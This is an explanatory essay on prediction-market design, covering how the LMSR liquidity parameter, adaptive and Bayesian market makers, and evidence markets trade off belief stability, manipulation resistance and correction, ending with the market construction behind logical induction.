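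John Maynard Keynes drew this distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always increases the amount of evidence the reasoner has, which Keynes called the weight of the evidence. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later described a related property, resilience. A probability is resilient if learning any of a set of relevant facts would change it little. After two tosses, one more toss can change the probability by at most 10 percentage points; after 200, by at most about a quarter of a point.

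Hannes Leitgeb explains outright belief in terms of stability. On his theory, a rational person believes a claim if its probability is high and would stay high, above one half for instance, whatever she learned that was compatible with the claim. Suppose a detective gives three suspects probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%. She can believe that one of the two likeliest suspects did it (85%), because no clue about who did it that is compatible with this belief would lower its probability below 72%. In a lottery with 100 tickets, the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 99%, but learning that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2 would lower it to 50%. Someone who considers the tickets one by one should therefore not believe outright that ticket 1 will lose.

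In the coin example, stability comes from past evidence, not from how much the question matters. When the stakes are the same, the least stable belief may be the one most worth investigating. With b at $100, seeing one more toss before betting on the next is worth $2.01 to a risk-neutral source after two tosses, but about a tenth of a cent after 200.

The price can become stable in this way even when b is fixed. A source that knows the full record and sees one more head will push the price to 60% after two tosses, at a stake of $22.31, but only to 50.2% after 200, at a stake of 49 cents. The resistance is the same in both cases, but the price moves less after 200 tosses because one more head changes the source's own estimate less.

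When sources don't know the record, keeping b fixed gives later sources more weight. Suppose cautious sources with a = 0.1 trade once each, and each considers only its own evidence. With b fixed at $10, each source closes half of the gap in log-odds between the price and its own belief. After ten trades, the last source's belief has half of the weight and the first source's has less than a thousandth. If the operator instead raises b by $10 after every trade, without changing the price, successive sources close a half, a third, a quarter of the gap, and so on. The ten sources' beliefs and the starting belief then all have equal weight. This equal-weight average is still not Bayesian updating, since independent pieces of evidence should add up, but it keeps the order of arrival from affecting the result.

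### Resistance that grows with trading

An operator can't simply enter a larger b into the price formula. The price depends on the surplus of "yes" shares divided by b, so raising b pulls the price towards 50%. If the price is 80%, with b at $100 and a surplus of 138.63 shares, doubling b would cut the price to 66.7% even though nobody had learned anything.

Othman, Sandholm and colleagues (2010), in *A Practical Liquidity-Sensitive Automated Market Maker*, avoid these jumps by making b depend continuously on the number of shares sold. They keep the LMSR's cost function but set

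b(q) = α·Σ qᵢ,

where qᵢ is the number of shares sold of outcome i and α is a small positive constant. Traders can only buy in this market, so those who want to bet against a claim buy "no" shares. The total therefore never falls, and neither does b.

Suppose α is 0.05 and traders have bought equal numbers of "yes" and "no" shares. The table shows the price of a "yes" share after someone buys 100 more.

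| Shares of each outcome already sold | LMSR with b fixed at $100 | Liquidity-sensitive LMSR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73.1 cents | 75.1 cents |
| 10,000 | 73.1 cents | 55.9 cents |

Under the fixed rule, the price starts at 50 cents and moves by the same amount no matter how much trading came before. Under the liquidity-sensitive rule, it starts at 53.5 cents, and b is $100 in the first row and $1,000 in the second. Othman and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin, where the thousandth toss changes the estimate much less than the first.

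A drawback of this design is that prices are no longer probabilities. At the starting price of 53.5 cents each, "yes" and "no" shares together cost $1.07, though exactly one of them will pay $1. For n outcomes, the prices always sum to between 1 and 1 + α·n·ln n. Othman and colleagues treat the excess as a commission and suggest choosing α to match the 5% to 20% that bookmakers and other market makers usually take.

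They also prove that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. Suppose the cost of a set of shares doesn't depend on how a trader splits up the purchase. Then an extra share of outcome A must affect the price of B exactly as an extra share of B affects the price of A. If the prices also always add up to 1, the effects of an extra A share on all the prices must cancel out. By symmetry, so must the effects on A's price of one extra share of every outcome. Selling equal numbers of every outcome therefore never changes the prices, so the operator can't make them respond to volume.

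Higher prices also keep some information out of the market. When both shares cost 53.5 cents, a source whose belief is between 46.5% and 53.5% expects to lose by buying either, so it doesn't trade. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers* (Li and Wortman Vaughan, 2013) shows that any market maker in its buy-only framework whose liquidity adapts to volume cannot guarantee that a trader with enough money can make prices match its belief. A reasoner that uses such a market can see that the sources' belief is in some range, but not where in that range it is.

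In the liquidity-sensitive market, traders pay for the extra resistance. If the operator starts as though it had sold one share of each outcome, it can lose at most $1.07. If trading ends with 1,000 of each sold, it makes at least $68 whatever the answer. By contrast, the operator who raises b from $10 to $905 once the price reaches 90%, and rescales its records to keep the price there, increases its maximum loss from $6.93 to about $2,068, because traders could still push the price all the way to the other answer at the higher b. But tiny bets can swing the price at the start of the liquidity-sensitive market, when b is only 10 cents.

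Later designs have different drawbacks. *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework* (2014) includes a market that limits the operator's loss, rules out riskless profits and becomes more liquid as trade grows, but that market doesn't guarantee that buying a set of shares will never lower its price. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) adds a fee to pay for growing liquidity, but concludes that the approach needs more work to justify its use.

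### When the facts change

A larger problem with all the volume-based designs is that trading volume is a poor measure of evidence. Two stubborn traders can trade thousands of shares by betting against each other without either learning anything. The liquidity-sensitive rule would still raise resistance as if they had tossed the coin thousands of times.

Even genuine evidence can go out of date. In the liquidity-sensitive market, prices depend only on the ratio between the numbers of shares sold. Raising "yes" to 80 cents takes about 131 more shares when traders have bought 1,000 of each outcome, and about 1,307 when they have bought 10,000. This added resistance is reasonable if the earlier trades still bear on the question, but they may not after the world changes. In *A Bayesian Market Maker*, Brahma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2012) simulated a jump in the true value after a period of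 trading. The ordinary LMSR adapted quickly, and the liquidity-sensitive version adapted much more slowly.

How much a reasoner should update on a run of heads depends on whether it thinks the coin could have changed. Suppose it has seen 200 evenly split tosses, followed by ten heads in a row. If it is sure the coin is the same, its probability of heads on the next toss should rise from 50% to 52.4%. If it instead thinks there was a 1% chance that someone swapped in a two-headed coin just before those ten tosses, the ten heads raise the probability of a swap to 89% and the probability of heads on the next toss to about 95%. The first 200 tosses are still evidence about the old coin, but they now have little bearing on the next toss.

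### Lowering the reward as information loses value

An operator may instead want b to fall, because information can become less useful before the answer arrives. *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* gives the example of a market on whether US unemployment will fall below 5.8% by the end of 2015. A forecast becomes less useful as the year runs out, because the government has less time to act on it.

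Halving b when the price is 80% would by itself raise the price to 94.1%. The paper's solution is to multiply the recorded number of shares by the same factor as b. If b falls from $100 to $50, the operator reduces the recorded surplus from 138.63 to 69.31 shares, and the price stays at 80%. This changes only the figures used to set prices, and traders keep the shares they bought.

Sources now risk and earn half as much for the same move, and the operator's maximum loss doesn't rise. In this example, where the market opened at 50%, that loss falls from $69.31 to $58.16.

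The paper extends this to markets on many linked questions, such as how many gold medals Norway will win and in which events. Each group of securities can have its own schedule for reducing the reward, and the paper proves that prices stay the same as the schedules change. If the operator lowers the reward in only one group, sources can still earn as much as before for information that goes beyond that group's answer.

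The paper also covers information that becomes public all at once, at a known time. The operator of a market on 98 Olympic events may not have someone available to enter each winner. Just before a result comes out, the operator can switch to a cost function that pays traders nothing for information about that result but still pays the same for information about the other events. The paper works out exactly when such a switch is possible. It is possible in a design that another team used for a market on the 2012 US elections, but not in some markets, such as one where traders bet on two separate yes-or-no events and then learn only how many of them happened.

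This schedule fits Sudhir's argument closely, since the operator sets b by how much it would still pay for information, and b then determines resistance. Using one number for both is risky because, once b has fallen, a source can move the belief away from 80% with a smaller stake, even though the evidence that brought it there is no weaker.

### Paying for evidence by lowering b

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, lower b for a different reason. Ordinary prediction markets reveal what traders believe but not why. In an evidence market, traders can submit evidence as well as probabilities, and b falls as the total quality of the evidence rises. If the outcome that occurs had probability p before a trader's report and r after it, the trader receives

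b_new·log(r) − b_old·log(p).

Since log(r) is negative, a smaller b_new makes the payment larger. A trader who leaves the probability at 50% but submits evidence that lowers b from $100 to $80 earns $13.86, whatever the answer is. If the trader also moves the probability to 80%, and believes that figure, the trader expects to earn $19.27 for the change in belief and $10.01 for the evidence. In general, the expected payment for evidence is the fall in b times the entropy of the trader's reported belief, so evidence earns the most when the answer is uncertain.

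Hossain and colleagues prove that traders do best by reporting their true beliefs and submitting all their evidence, as long as an outside event settles the question. The operator can lose no more than in an ordinary LMSR with b fixed at its initial value. Hossain and colleagues don't test the design in experiments, and they assume that traders already have their evidence, so the theorem doesn't establish how much new research the market would attract.

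The measure of quality is harder to justify than the payment rule. For questions that an outside event will settle, Hossain and colleagues propose asking a language model for its probabilities before and after it reads the new evidence, and scoring the evidence by how far they move. This score rewards changes in probability but not weight. Suppose the model has seen two tosses of the coin, one heads and one tails, and someone submits the results of 198 more, evenly split. The model stays at 50%, so the evidence scores zero, even though it makes the belief far more stable. But if one submission moves the model from 50% to 80% and another moves it back, both count as quality and b falls twice, even though the model is no surer than when it started.

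Hossain and colleagues point out a further difficulty. When traders buy shares instead of reporting probabilities, submitting evidence moves the price even if nobody buys anything. They don't rescale the recorded shares as *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* does, so lowering b always pushes the price of a yes-or-no question away from 50%. At 80%, a fall in b from $100 to $80 raises the price to 85%, even if the evidence counts against the claim. Someone then has to trade to correct it.

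An evidence market can also settle a question that no outside event will answer, such as which language model is best at a task. Traders submit test questions, and after a set number the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for models that answered more of them correctly. The randomness limits what a trader can gain by withholding evidence, but it makes the result less reliable. Suppose the market collects 1,000 test questions and a trader holds 50 of them. With a certain amount of randomness, withholding those 50 can change either of two models' chances of winning by at most 2.5 percentage points, but a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly beats one that answers 30% only 65% of the time.

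### Inferring how much to resist

None of these schedules can both keep a price steady when the evidence is good and let it move when the world changes. Brahma and colleagues' Bayesian Market Maker is designed to do both by treating each trade as evidence about the true value. It keeps an estimate of that value and a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. If someone buys at 60 cents, the buyer probably has information that the value is higher, so the market maker raises its estimate. The estimate moves further when the variance is high. As trades accumulate, the variance falls, so the price moves less and the gap between buying and selling prices narrows.

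An earlier market maker of this kind became overconfident after many trades. Its variance fell so low that it responded very slowly to a jump. Brahma and colleagues added a check on the most recent trades (five or ten in their experiments with people). The market maker doubles its uncertainty if doing so would explain these trades better. For example, a long run of purchases is unlikely if the price is right, so such a run makes the price easier to move, while balanced buying and selling makes it harder to move.

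They compared it with an LMSR in 1,000 simulated markets of 200 steps each. Values ran from 0 to 100, and at every step the true value had a 1% chance of jumping. Moderate jumps had a standard deviation of 5 points, while extreme jumps could land anywhere from 0 to 100.

| Jumps | Market maker | Average profit | Typical distance from true value | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Bayesian | 2,081 | 2.9 | 9,480 |
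| Moderate | LMSR | −2,457 | 5.4 | 8,662 |
| Extreme | Bayesian | 603 | 8.8 | 50,184 |
| Extreme | LMSR | −1,898 | 10.8 | 8,384 |

The Bayesian Market Maker was more accurate on average and made money, but its losses have no upper limit. It can keep selling at bad prices when its inference is wrong. In other simulations, with more sophisticated automated traders, its worst loss was 689,536, compared with a maximum of 10,397 for the LMSR.

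Brahma and colleagues also ran six experiments in which groups of 9 to 17 people traded in two equivalent markets at once, one run by the Bayesian market maker and the other by the LMSR. The Bayesian market maker made more money in five of the six experiments. Its prices, once they had time to settle, were also closer to the true value in five. The groups were small, and one participant who was willing to pay 100 for a share accounted for about 30,000 of the Bayesian market maker's 47,232 profit in the first experiment. In the fourth experiment, the Bayesian market maker lost 10,589 while the LMSR lost 2,619. The true value in that experiment was about 19, far below the starting price of 50, and Brahma and colleagues suspect that people were slow to sell the shares they had been given.

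Bayesian Investor's post on the Good Judgment Project suggests a similar but simpler rule. The market maker offers the most liquidity near prices where traders have already traded a lot. If news moves the price to a new level, resistance is low there until trading builds up again. The post includes sample code but no test of how well the rule forecasts.

*Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* shows that an operator can let liquidity fall as well as rise without risking unlimited losses. Its market maker blends several cost functions with different levels of liquidity and adjusts the blend after each trade. An extra fee prevents traders from making a riskless profit from the adjustments. The paper proves that, over a long run of trades, the market maker performs nearly as well as the best sequence of liquidity levels chosen with hindsight. It measures performance by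 how much trades move the price and how much the operator could lose. Neither measures whether a reasoner's belief is accurate, so the guarantee is more useful for running an exchange than for finding the truth.

### Which schedule to use

If sources know the evidence behind the current belief, a fixed b may be enough, because they will move a well-supported belief only as far as new evidence warrants. If each source knows only its own evidence and the facts are unlikely to change, as is often the case for questions about historical events, resistance should rise, preferably with the amount of independent evidence rather than with trading volume. For a question like who is winning an election campaign, the reasoner also needs a way to lower resistance when recent evidence stops fitting the existing belief. The Bayesian Market Maker can do this, but only for an operator who can survive an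 occasional very large loss.

The case for lowering b over time is strongest when a decision has a deadline. Once the doctor has treated her patient and can't reverse the treatment, she has little reason to order another test, so b should fall. The results she already has should still count in full. If only b protects her belief, lowering b lets a source with little at stake undo what she learned from those tests. She can avoid this by keeping the results and checking any later claim against them.

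## Making a valued belief expensive to manipulate

When a belief decides something important, others can gain by manipulating it. If the doctor treats her patient whenever she thinks the probability of illness is above 50%, the company that sells the drug gains by pushing her estimate above 50%, whether or not the patient is ill. This gives her a second reason to resist updating, separate from how much she values information. A high b makes her harder to mislead, but how much that protects her depends on what the company stands to gain and who is ready to counter its claims.

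### What a false push costs

A manipulator is a source that wants the reasoner to hold a certain belief whether or not the evidence supports it. Suppose a manipulator knows the evidence supports a probability of q but moves the price from q to r. If it holds its shares until the answer is known, it expects to lose b times the relative entropy of q with respect to r. An honest source would expect to earn the same amount by moving the price back.

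If b is $100 and the evidence supports 50%, pushing the belief to 55% costs an average of 50 cents. Pushing it to 60% costs $2.04, to 80% costs $22.31, and to 99% costs $161.45. For small pushes, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance, so slight distortions are cheap. Doubling b doubles each loss.

If someone moves the price from 80% back to 50%, the manipulator's loss pays for the correction and the operator pays nothing extra. Each time the manipulator pushes the price up to 80% again, it expects to lose another $22.31, so ten such pushes cost it $223.14. The source correcting the price has to stake $47.00 each time, and it needs some reason to think the push carried no information.

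If nobody reacts, the manipulator may pay nothing. It can push the price from 50% to 80%, wait until the doctor has acted, and sell its shares as the price falls back to 50%. It then recovers all its money whatever b is, though a higher b means it needs more money in the meantime. The doctor can prevent this by closing the market when she makes her decision, which forces the manipulator to hold its shares until the answer is known.

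### False identities

A manipulator can't escape these costs in the LMSR by trading under many names. As Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, each trader pays off the one before, so the total depends only on the first and last prices. With b at $100, one account needs a stake of $91.63 to move the belief from 50% to 80%. Three accounts that move it to 60%, 70% and 80% need $22.31, $28.77 and $40.55, which also total $91.63, so the operator doesn't need to know who is trading.

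The protection fails if the reasoner gives each new identity influence for free. Suppose every new source receives $10 so that newcomers can have some effect. A manipulator with ten false identities then has $100, enough to take the belief to 80%. Raising b to $200 increases the number of identities needed to 19, which is no obstacle if they cost nothing to create. If the claim proves false, the manipulator loses only the money the reasoner gave it and can create new identities.

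A manipulator can also use free influence to manufacture a good record. One identity spends its $10 pushing the price from 50% to 54.8%, and another stakes $9.09 to push it back. If the claim is false, the second identity ends with $20. If the claim is true, the first ends with $19.09. These trades don't increase the pair's combined influence, but the manipulator can keep the winner and replace the loser with a newcomer that brings another free $10. After several questions, it controls a source that looks reliable and has real influence.

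The simplest defence is to require newcomers to bring their own stake. A reasoner that can't do this can divide a fixed total stake among all newcomers. A manipulator then can't increase the total by creating false identities, but creating many of them still leaves honest newcomers with almost nothing.

A limit on what each account can stake also gives people a reason to create fake accounts, and it restrains the people who would correct a false price. During the 2024 presidential election, the American exchange PredictIt limited each trader to $850. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that PredictIt's prices were less accurate than those of exchanges without a cap. Over the final month, PredictIt gave Donald Trump an average chance of 53%, while the uncapped exchanges gave him 57% to 60%. The paper says this is what one would expect if the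 cap stops profit-seeking traders from holding enough of the volume to set the price. One election is weak evidence for that, since the markets that gave the winner the highest chance would score best whatever the reason for their prices.

### Laboratory markets

In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published an early experiment on market manipulation. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) describe the design in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*. Traders dealt in an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one of the two amounts it would not pay, and half knew the second, so together they had enough information to identify the correct amount. In the manipulation sessions, some traders were also paid more when the median price was higher. Their manipulation was ineffective because the other traders knew that some traders wanted a high price and allowed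 for it.

A follow-up by Oprea and others added observers, who watched the market and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. The manipulators earned a bonus that depended on how many observers guessed a target value. They tried to move prices, but this did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

In both experiments the manipulators bore their own trading losses. Deck and his co-authors removed this restraint. They told their manipulators the true value, gave them plenty of cash, and paid them only according to how much the observers invested in the wrong answer. Eight ordinary traders took part, and one of four manipulators was active in 16 of the 20 rounds. The manipulators destroyed the market's ability to pool information and misled the observers, although unaccepted offers to buy and sell remained informative.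 Each version of the experiment ran in a single session, so one unusual group of traders could have affected the result.

These were auction markets with no b to adjust, but an LMSR would have the same problem. A high b deters only people who mind losing their bets, and Deck's manipulators had money and nothing to lose by spending it.

Manipulators can also do harm without moving the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that managers underused prices when the market had manipulators. Suspicion of manipulation led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating. By Bayes's rule, those managers gave good evidence too little weight.

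### How a manipulator can improve accuracy

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, add a manipulator with a target price to a standard model of a financial market. If the other traders are uncertain about the target, its average value has no effect on prices, because traders already allow for it. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it makes informed trading more profitable, which encourages people to become informed.

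*Rah Price Manipulators*, a blog post on the model, says that a manipulator who buys raises the price if everyone else's actions stay the same. But when others know that manipulators may be present, they trade more and do more research, and prices become more accurate on average across everything the manipulator might want. The post adds that this isn't "an absolute guarantee".

A similar effect can occur in the LMSR. Suppose b is $100 and the question starts at 50%. The first source is equally likely to be honest or a manipulator. An honest source runs the 80% test and reports the result, while a manipulator pushes the price to 80% or 20% at random. A second, risk-neutral source can run another equally accurate test for $15.

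If there were no manipulators, everyone could trust a price of 80%. The second test would then be worth $12.65, and nobody would run it. But half of first sources are manipulators, so a price of 80% justifies a belief of only 65%. This raises the value of the second test to $17.65, and the second source runs it. The manipulators therefore make the final belief more accurate on average, leaving 0.471 nats of entropy instead of 0.500.

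At b = $200, however, the second source would have run its test even without manipulators. The manipulators then only destroy information, raising the remaining entropy from 0.374 to 0.471 nats. So they help only when their presence prompts research that nobody would have done otherwise. The example also assumes that the second source knows how common manipulators are and has enough money to act on that knowledge. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), which announces an earlier version of their model, likewise says that the model assumes indifference to risk.

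### Deliberate pushes in real markets

The results of the largest field test are less reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people traded a play currency they could convert into charitable donations. In each market, they chose at random whether to use bets to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

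The pushes opened a 10-point gap between the markets they raised and those they lowered. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, so more than half of the manipulation's effect remained after two months. In a follow-up in 110 markets, with four-point pushes and a currency that traders could redeem for dollars, prices also recovered partially.

Some markets recovered faster than others. The table shows how much of the original gap had closed after a week.

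| Feature of the market | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| The forecasting site Metaculus had the same question | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |

Only the first difference is significant at the 5% level, but all three are in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts. In that model, recovery depends on the number of traders and how much they treat the price as evidence. In a simulated market with 11 traders, about 40% of a push disappeared, but none of it did when the traders adopted the current price as their belief. A separate estimate on Metaculus gives traders something to rely on besides the price.

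Manifold doesn't use the LMSR. Its automated market maker holds reserves of "yes" and "no" shares, and in a market that opens at 50% it keeps the product of the two reserves constant. The result therefore doesn't measure the effect of b, though the small sums involved may partly explain the result. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which a push would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, or $2 at its purchase price. In an LMSR, someone who reversed a $2 push from 50% to 55% would expect to earn about 10 cents, hardly worth the time it takes to notice the push. The pushes were also small enough to look plausible, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that much larger ones would persuade fewer people.

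Other studies found faster recovery. Rasooly and Rozzi cite the economist Colin Camerer, whose large bets at racetracks had no visible effect on the odds after about 20 minutes. But he cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and the other bettors may have broadly agreed on what the odds should be.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a manipulator who keeps trading instead of pushing once. The market has 100 well-informed traders and one rich trader with a fixed, mistaken valuation. The paper's analysis predicts that the lasting error in the price equals the rich trader's share of all the money multiplied by the error in its valuation. If the true figure is 50% and a trader with half the money insists on 60%, the price settles at 55%. In the simulations, the rich trader needed about 40% of the money to distort prices meaningfully, and the well-informed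 traders profited from the distortion. When every trader fully adopted the market price as its own valuation, the price recovered more slowly and began to oscillate. This market isn't an LMSR either, and the other traders' wealth limits the error.

### Gains outside the market

A manipulator weighs its expected trading loss against what it gains elsewhere. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 50%, and the manipulator gains $1 for every percentage point it raises the belief. Suppose also that it has to hold its shares until the answer is known, and that nobody corrects the price before the reasoner acts.

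| b | Most profitable push | Expected trading loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | to 95.2% | $8.55 |
| $100 | to 70.7% | $9.41 |
| $200 | to 61.8% | $5.73 |
| $1,000 | to 52.5% | $1.25 |

Raising b shrinks the distortion but never removes it, because a manipulator always gains more than they lose from a small enough push on the price. When b is already high, raising it further also shrinks the reward for correcting the price, which equals the manipulator's loss.

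The size of the most profitable push depends only on the ratio of the outside gain to b. If a question becomes twice as important to everyone and the reasoner doubles b, the manipulator pushes as far as before. Sudhir's rule of matching b to the value of information therefore keeps pushes from growing only if manipulators' gains grow no faster than the reasoner's gains.

Data from the Polymarket exchange show a similar balance. In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) linked 173.7 million trades to news articles that quoted the odds. They estimated how much one-sided trading accompanies a five-point move, and how often the press quotes a market within a week of such a move. Between the least and most prominent fifths of markets, the amount of trading rises from $5,171 to $56,927, and the chance of a citation rises from 0.55% to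 6.93%. That works out to between $0.7 million and $1.0 million of trading per cited move at every level of prominence. More prominent markets are harder to move, but a manipulator who wants publicity gets about the same value for money in any of them.

These figures measure the money that flowed with price changes, most of which may have been honest responses to news. A manipulator's actual loss would be much smaller, because it could sell its shares later. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that campaigns, industry groups and governments routinely spend more than this on less credible forms of publicity.

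A decision with a threshold can be even cheaper to influence. Suppose the evidence gives the doctor's patient a 40% chance of being ill. The doctor gains or loses $500 by treating, as before, so she shouldn't treat. The 80% test is worth $100 to her, and she can pay for it without losing on average as long as b is below about $539. At that b, the drug company expects to lose only $10.85 by pushing the price to the 50% threshold, and slightly more by pushing it past. No b that the doctor can afford would deter a company that earns $300 from a treatment. That would take a b of about $14,900, and she would then expect to pay $2,764 for a test worth $100.

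A manipulator may also be able to change the answer that settles the bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies very short-term contracts on an asset's price. Traders who held a contract bought or sold the asset near the deadline to move the price that determined their payout. Someone who can do this has no reason to fear being wrong. A larger b makes the problem worse because it lets the trader take a larger position before the contract's price moves against them.

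### Bluffing

Sources with no outside interest can still gain by misleading each other. In *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, Chen, Reeves and colleagues study risk-neutral traders who can trade several times in a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) market. They prove that honest betting at the first opportunity is an equilibrium if the traders' signals are independent given the answer. Two medical tests meet this condition if an error in one makes an error in the other no more or less likely. Under this condition, a trader expects to earn less by misleading the next trader, or by letting that trader go first, than by reporting at once.

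Without that condition, bluffing can be profitable. Suppose the question is whether two fair coins both landed heads. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again. If Bob trusted her completely, Alice could set the price at 50% after seeing tails, as if she had seen heads. Bob would then raise the price to 100% if he had seen heads, and Alice could move it to zero for an unlimited profit.

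Bob therefore has to hold back. Chen and colleagues work out an equilibrium in which Alice either makes an honest first trade or pretends to have heads. For fair coins, their formula implies that she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails, and that Bob stops at 75% when he has heads. If b is $100, Alice earns $69.31 less in the first round by bluffing than by trading honestly. But half the time Bob has heads, and she then earns $138.63 by correcting him, so on average bluffing earns her as much as honesty. Doubling b doubles both amounts and doesn't change how often she bluffs. Her last trade corrects the price, but a reasoner who acts before then may act on a bluff.

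Chen and colleagues also show that traders may withhold information, though in a different kind of market, where the winners share all the money bet. A trader who is 80% sure, and expects someone who knows the answer to trade next, moves the probability only to 64%.

### True but selected evidence

*Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (2012) sets out conditions under which traders in a scoring-rule market report honestly. One is that each trader takes part only once and influences the others only through their report. Most persuasion breaks this condition. For example, a company can publish a favourable study and let other people trade on it.

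Suppose a persuader runs the 80% test twice and gets one positive and one negative result. Together the results leave the probability at 50%, but the persuader publishes only the positive one. Other sources assume it ran the test once, and they raise the price to 80%. The persuader hasn't lied or staked any money. With b at $100, the sources that believed it have an expected loss of $22.31, given both results.

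The persuader can collect this money by trading the price back to 50% once the reasoner has acted. It can expect to earn $22.31, or twice as much if b is $200, so raising b increases its profit. The evidence market of Hossain and colleagues could even pay the persuader for submitting the favourable result, because the operator can rate only the evidence it receives, not what someone has left out.

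A higher b does help in one way, because it pays more to whoever finds the missing result. If obtaining the laboratory's records costs $5, a risk-neutral source that suspects there was a second, negative test will look for it only if b is above about $22. The less sure the source is that the test exists, the higher b has to be. The reasoner can also reduce the problem directly by asking how many tests the persuader ran and weighting the report as Bayes's rule prescribes for selected evidence.

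### When a higher b slows the correction

Raising b makes a false push harder to reverse as well as harder to make. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a push of a given size to last longer in a high-value market, because traders who are cautious or short of money find it harder to undo and because an expensive trade may look better informed.

For example, suppose the ten cautious sources from earlier, each with a = 0.1, all believe 50%, and a manipulator pushes the price up and holds its shares. The ten then trade until none wants to trade further. The fraction of the push that survives, in log-odds, is b/(b + 100). The second and third columns below describe a manipulator that can afford to reach 80% at any b. The last two describe one that can lose only $91.63.

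| b | Stake needed to reach 80% | Belief after the ten respond | Belief that a $91.63 stake reaches | Belief after the ten respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $9.16 | 53.1% | over 99.9% | 71.0% |
| $100 | $91.63 | 66.7% | 80% | 66.7% |
| $1,000 | $916.29 | 77.9% | 54.4% | 54.0% |

A higher b protects the belief against the manipulator with a fixed budget, but going from $10 to $100 achieves little because the weaker correction cancels most of the benefit. Against the manipulator that can reach 80% regardless, a higher b costs the manipulator more but does lasting harm by leaving the reasoner further from the truth.

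If the other sources are instead indifferent to risk and have plenty of money, they return the belief to 50% at any b, and they earn more for doing so when b is higher. Raising b is therefore safest when honest sources have more money than the manipulator and can tell that its push had no information behind it.

An operator that discovers the price has been pushed in the wrong direction can trade it back itself, without waiting for better-informed traders. b doesn't prevent this, because any stake the operator puts up goes to its own market. In Sudhir's picture of the mind, nothing outside the market can make this correction, so a false belief lasts until better-informed sources have enough money to reverse it.

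## Reasoning about mathematics and questions that never resolve

In the examples so far, we could judge a reasoner's resistance against the correct answer given by Bayes's rule. Mathematics has no such benchmark. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two ways of being unsure what a computer program will print. Someone may not know the program's input, which might depend on a coin toss they didn't see, so they have to observe something to find out. Or they may know that the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even but not have done the calculation, in which case they only have to think.

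The laws of probability don't allow the second kind of uncertainty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

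An ideal Bayesian already knows every theorem, so it would pay nothing for a proof, but a real reasoner would pay for one. A logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) can handle a question that anyone with a computer can settle, such as whether a particular digit is a 7. If the reasoner gives this a 10% chance and sets the LMSR's liquidity parameter, b, at $100, someone who works out the digit expects to earn $32.51. But Bayes's rule doesn't show how far the reasoner's belief should move when someone offers a partial argument or proves a related theorem.

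### A market in theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues replace Bayes's rule with a market test. Their reasoner gives each statement in a formal language a probability, which is the price of a share worth $1 if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow "deductive process" adds proved theorems to a list. For example, on day n it could list every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

The sources are computer programs. On day n, a source reads the history of prices and places an order to buy or sell shares. The order must be efficiently computable, which here means that the time needed to compute it grows no faster than some polynomial in n. A source need not estimate whether a statement is true. For example, one source in the paper compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

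Orders must also change continuously with prices. Take the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". If a source bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price, the market would have no stable price. If its order instead changes continuously from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

A source exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains don't. To measure both, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every combination of truth values that the theorems proved so far haven't ruled out. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a source buys one share a day. It risks only a limited sum before the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no efficiently computable source can exploit.

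The paper gives an algorithm that produces such prices:

1. List all the efficiently computable sources, and let one more of them start trading each day.
2. Make copies of each source with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down any order that could lose a copy more than it has.
3. Add all the copies' orders together, multiplying the order of the k-th source's copy with budget $m by 2^(−k−m).
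4. On day n, search for prices at which this combined order can gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search will succeed. The theorem applies to a rule that raises the price of anything the combined order would buy and lowers the price of anything it would sell. Because orders change continuously with prices, some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the combined order buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither trade can make a profit.

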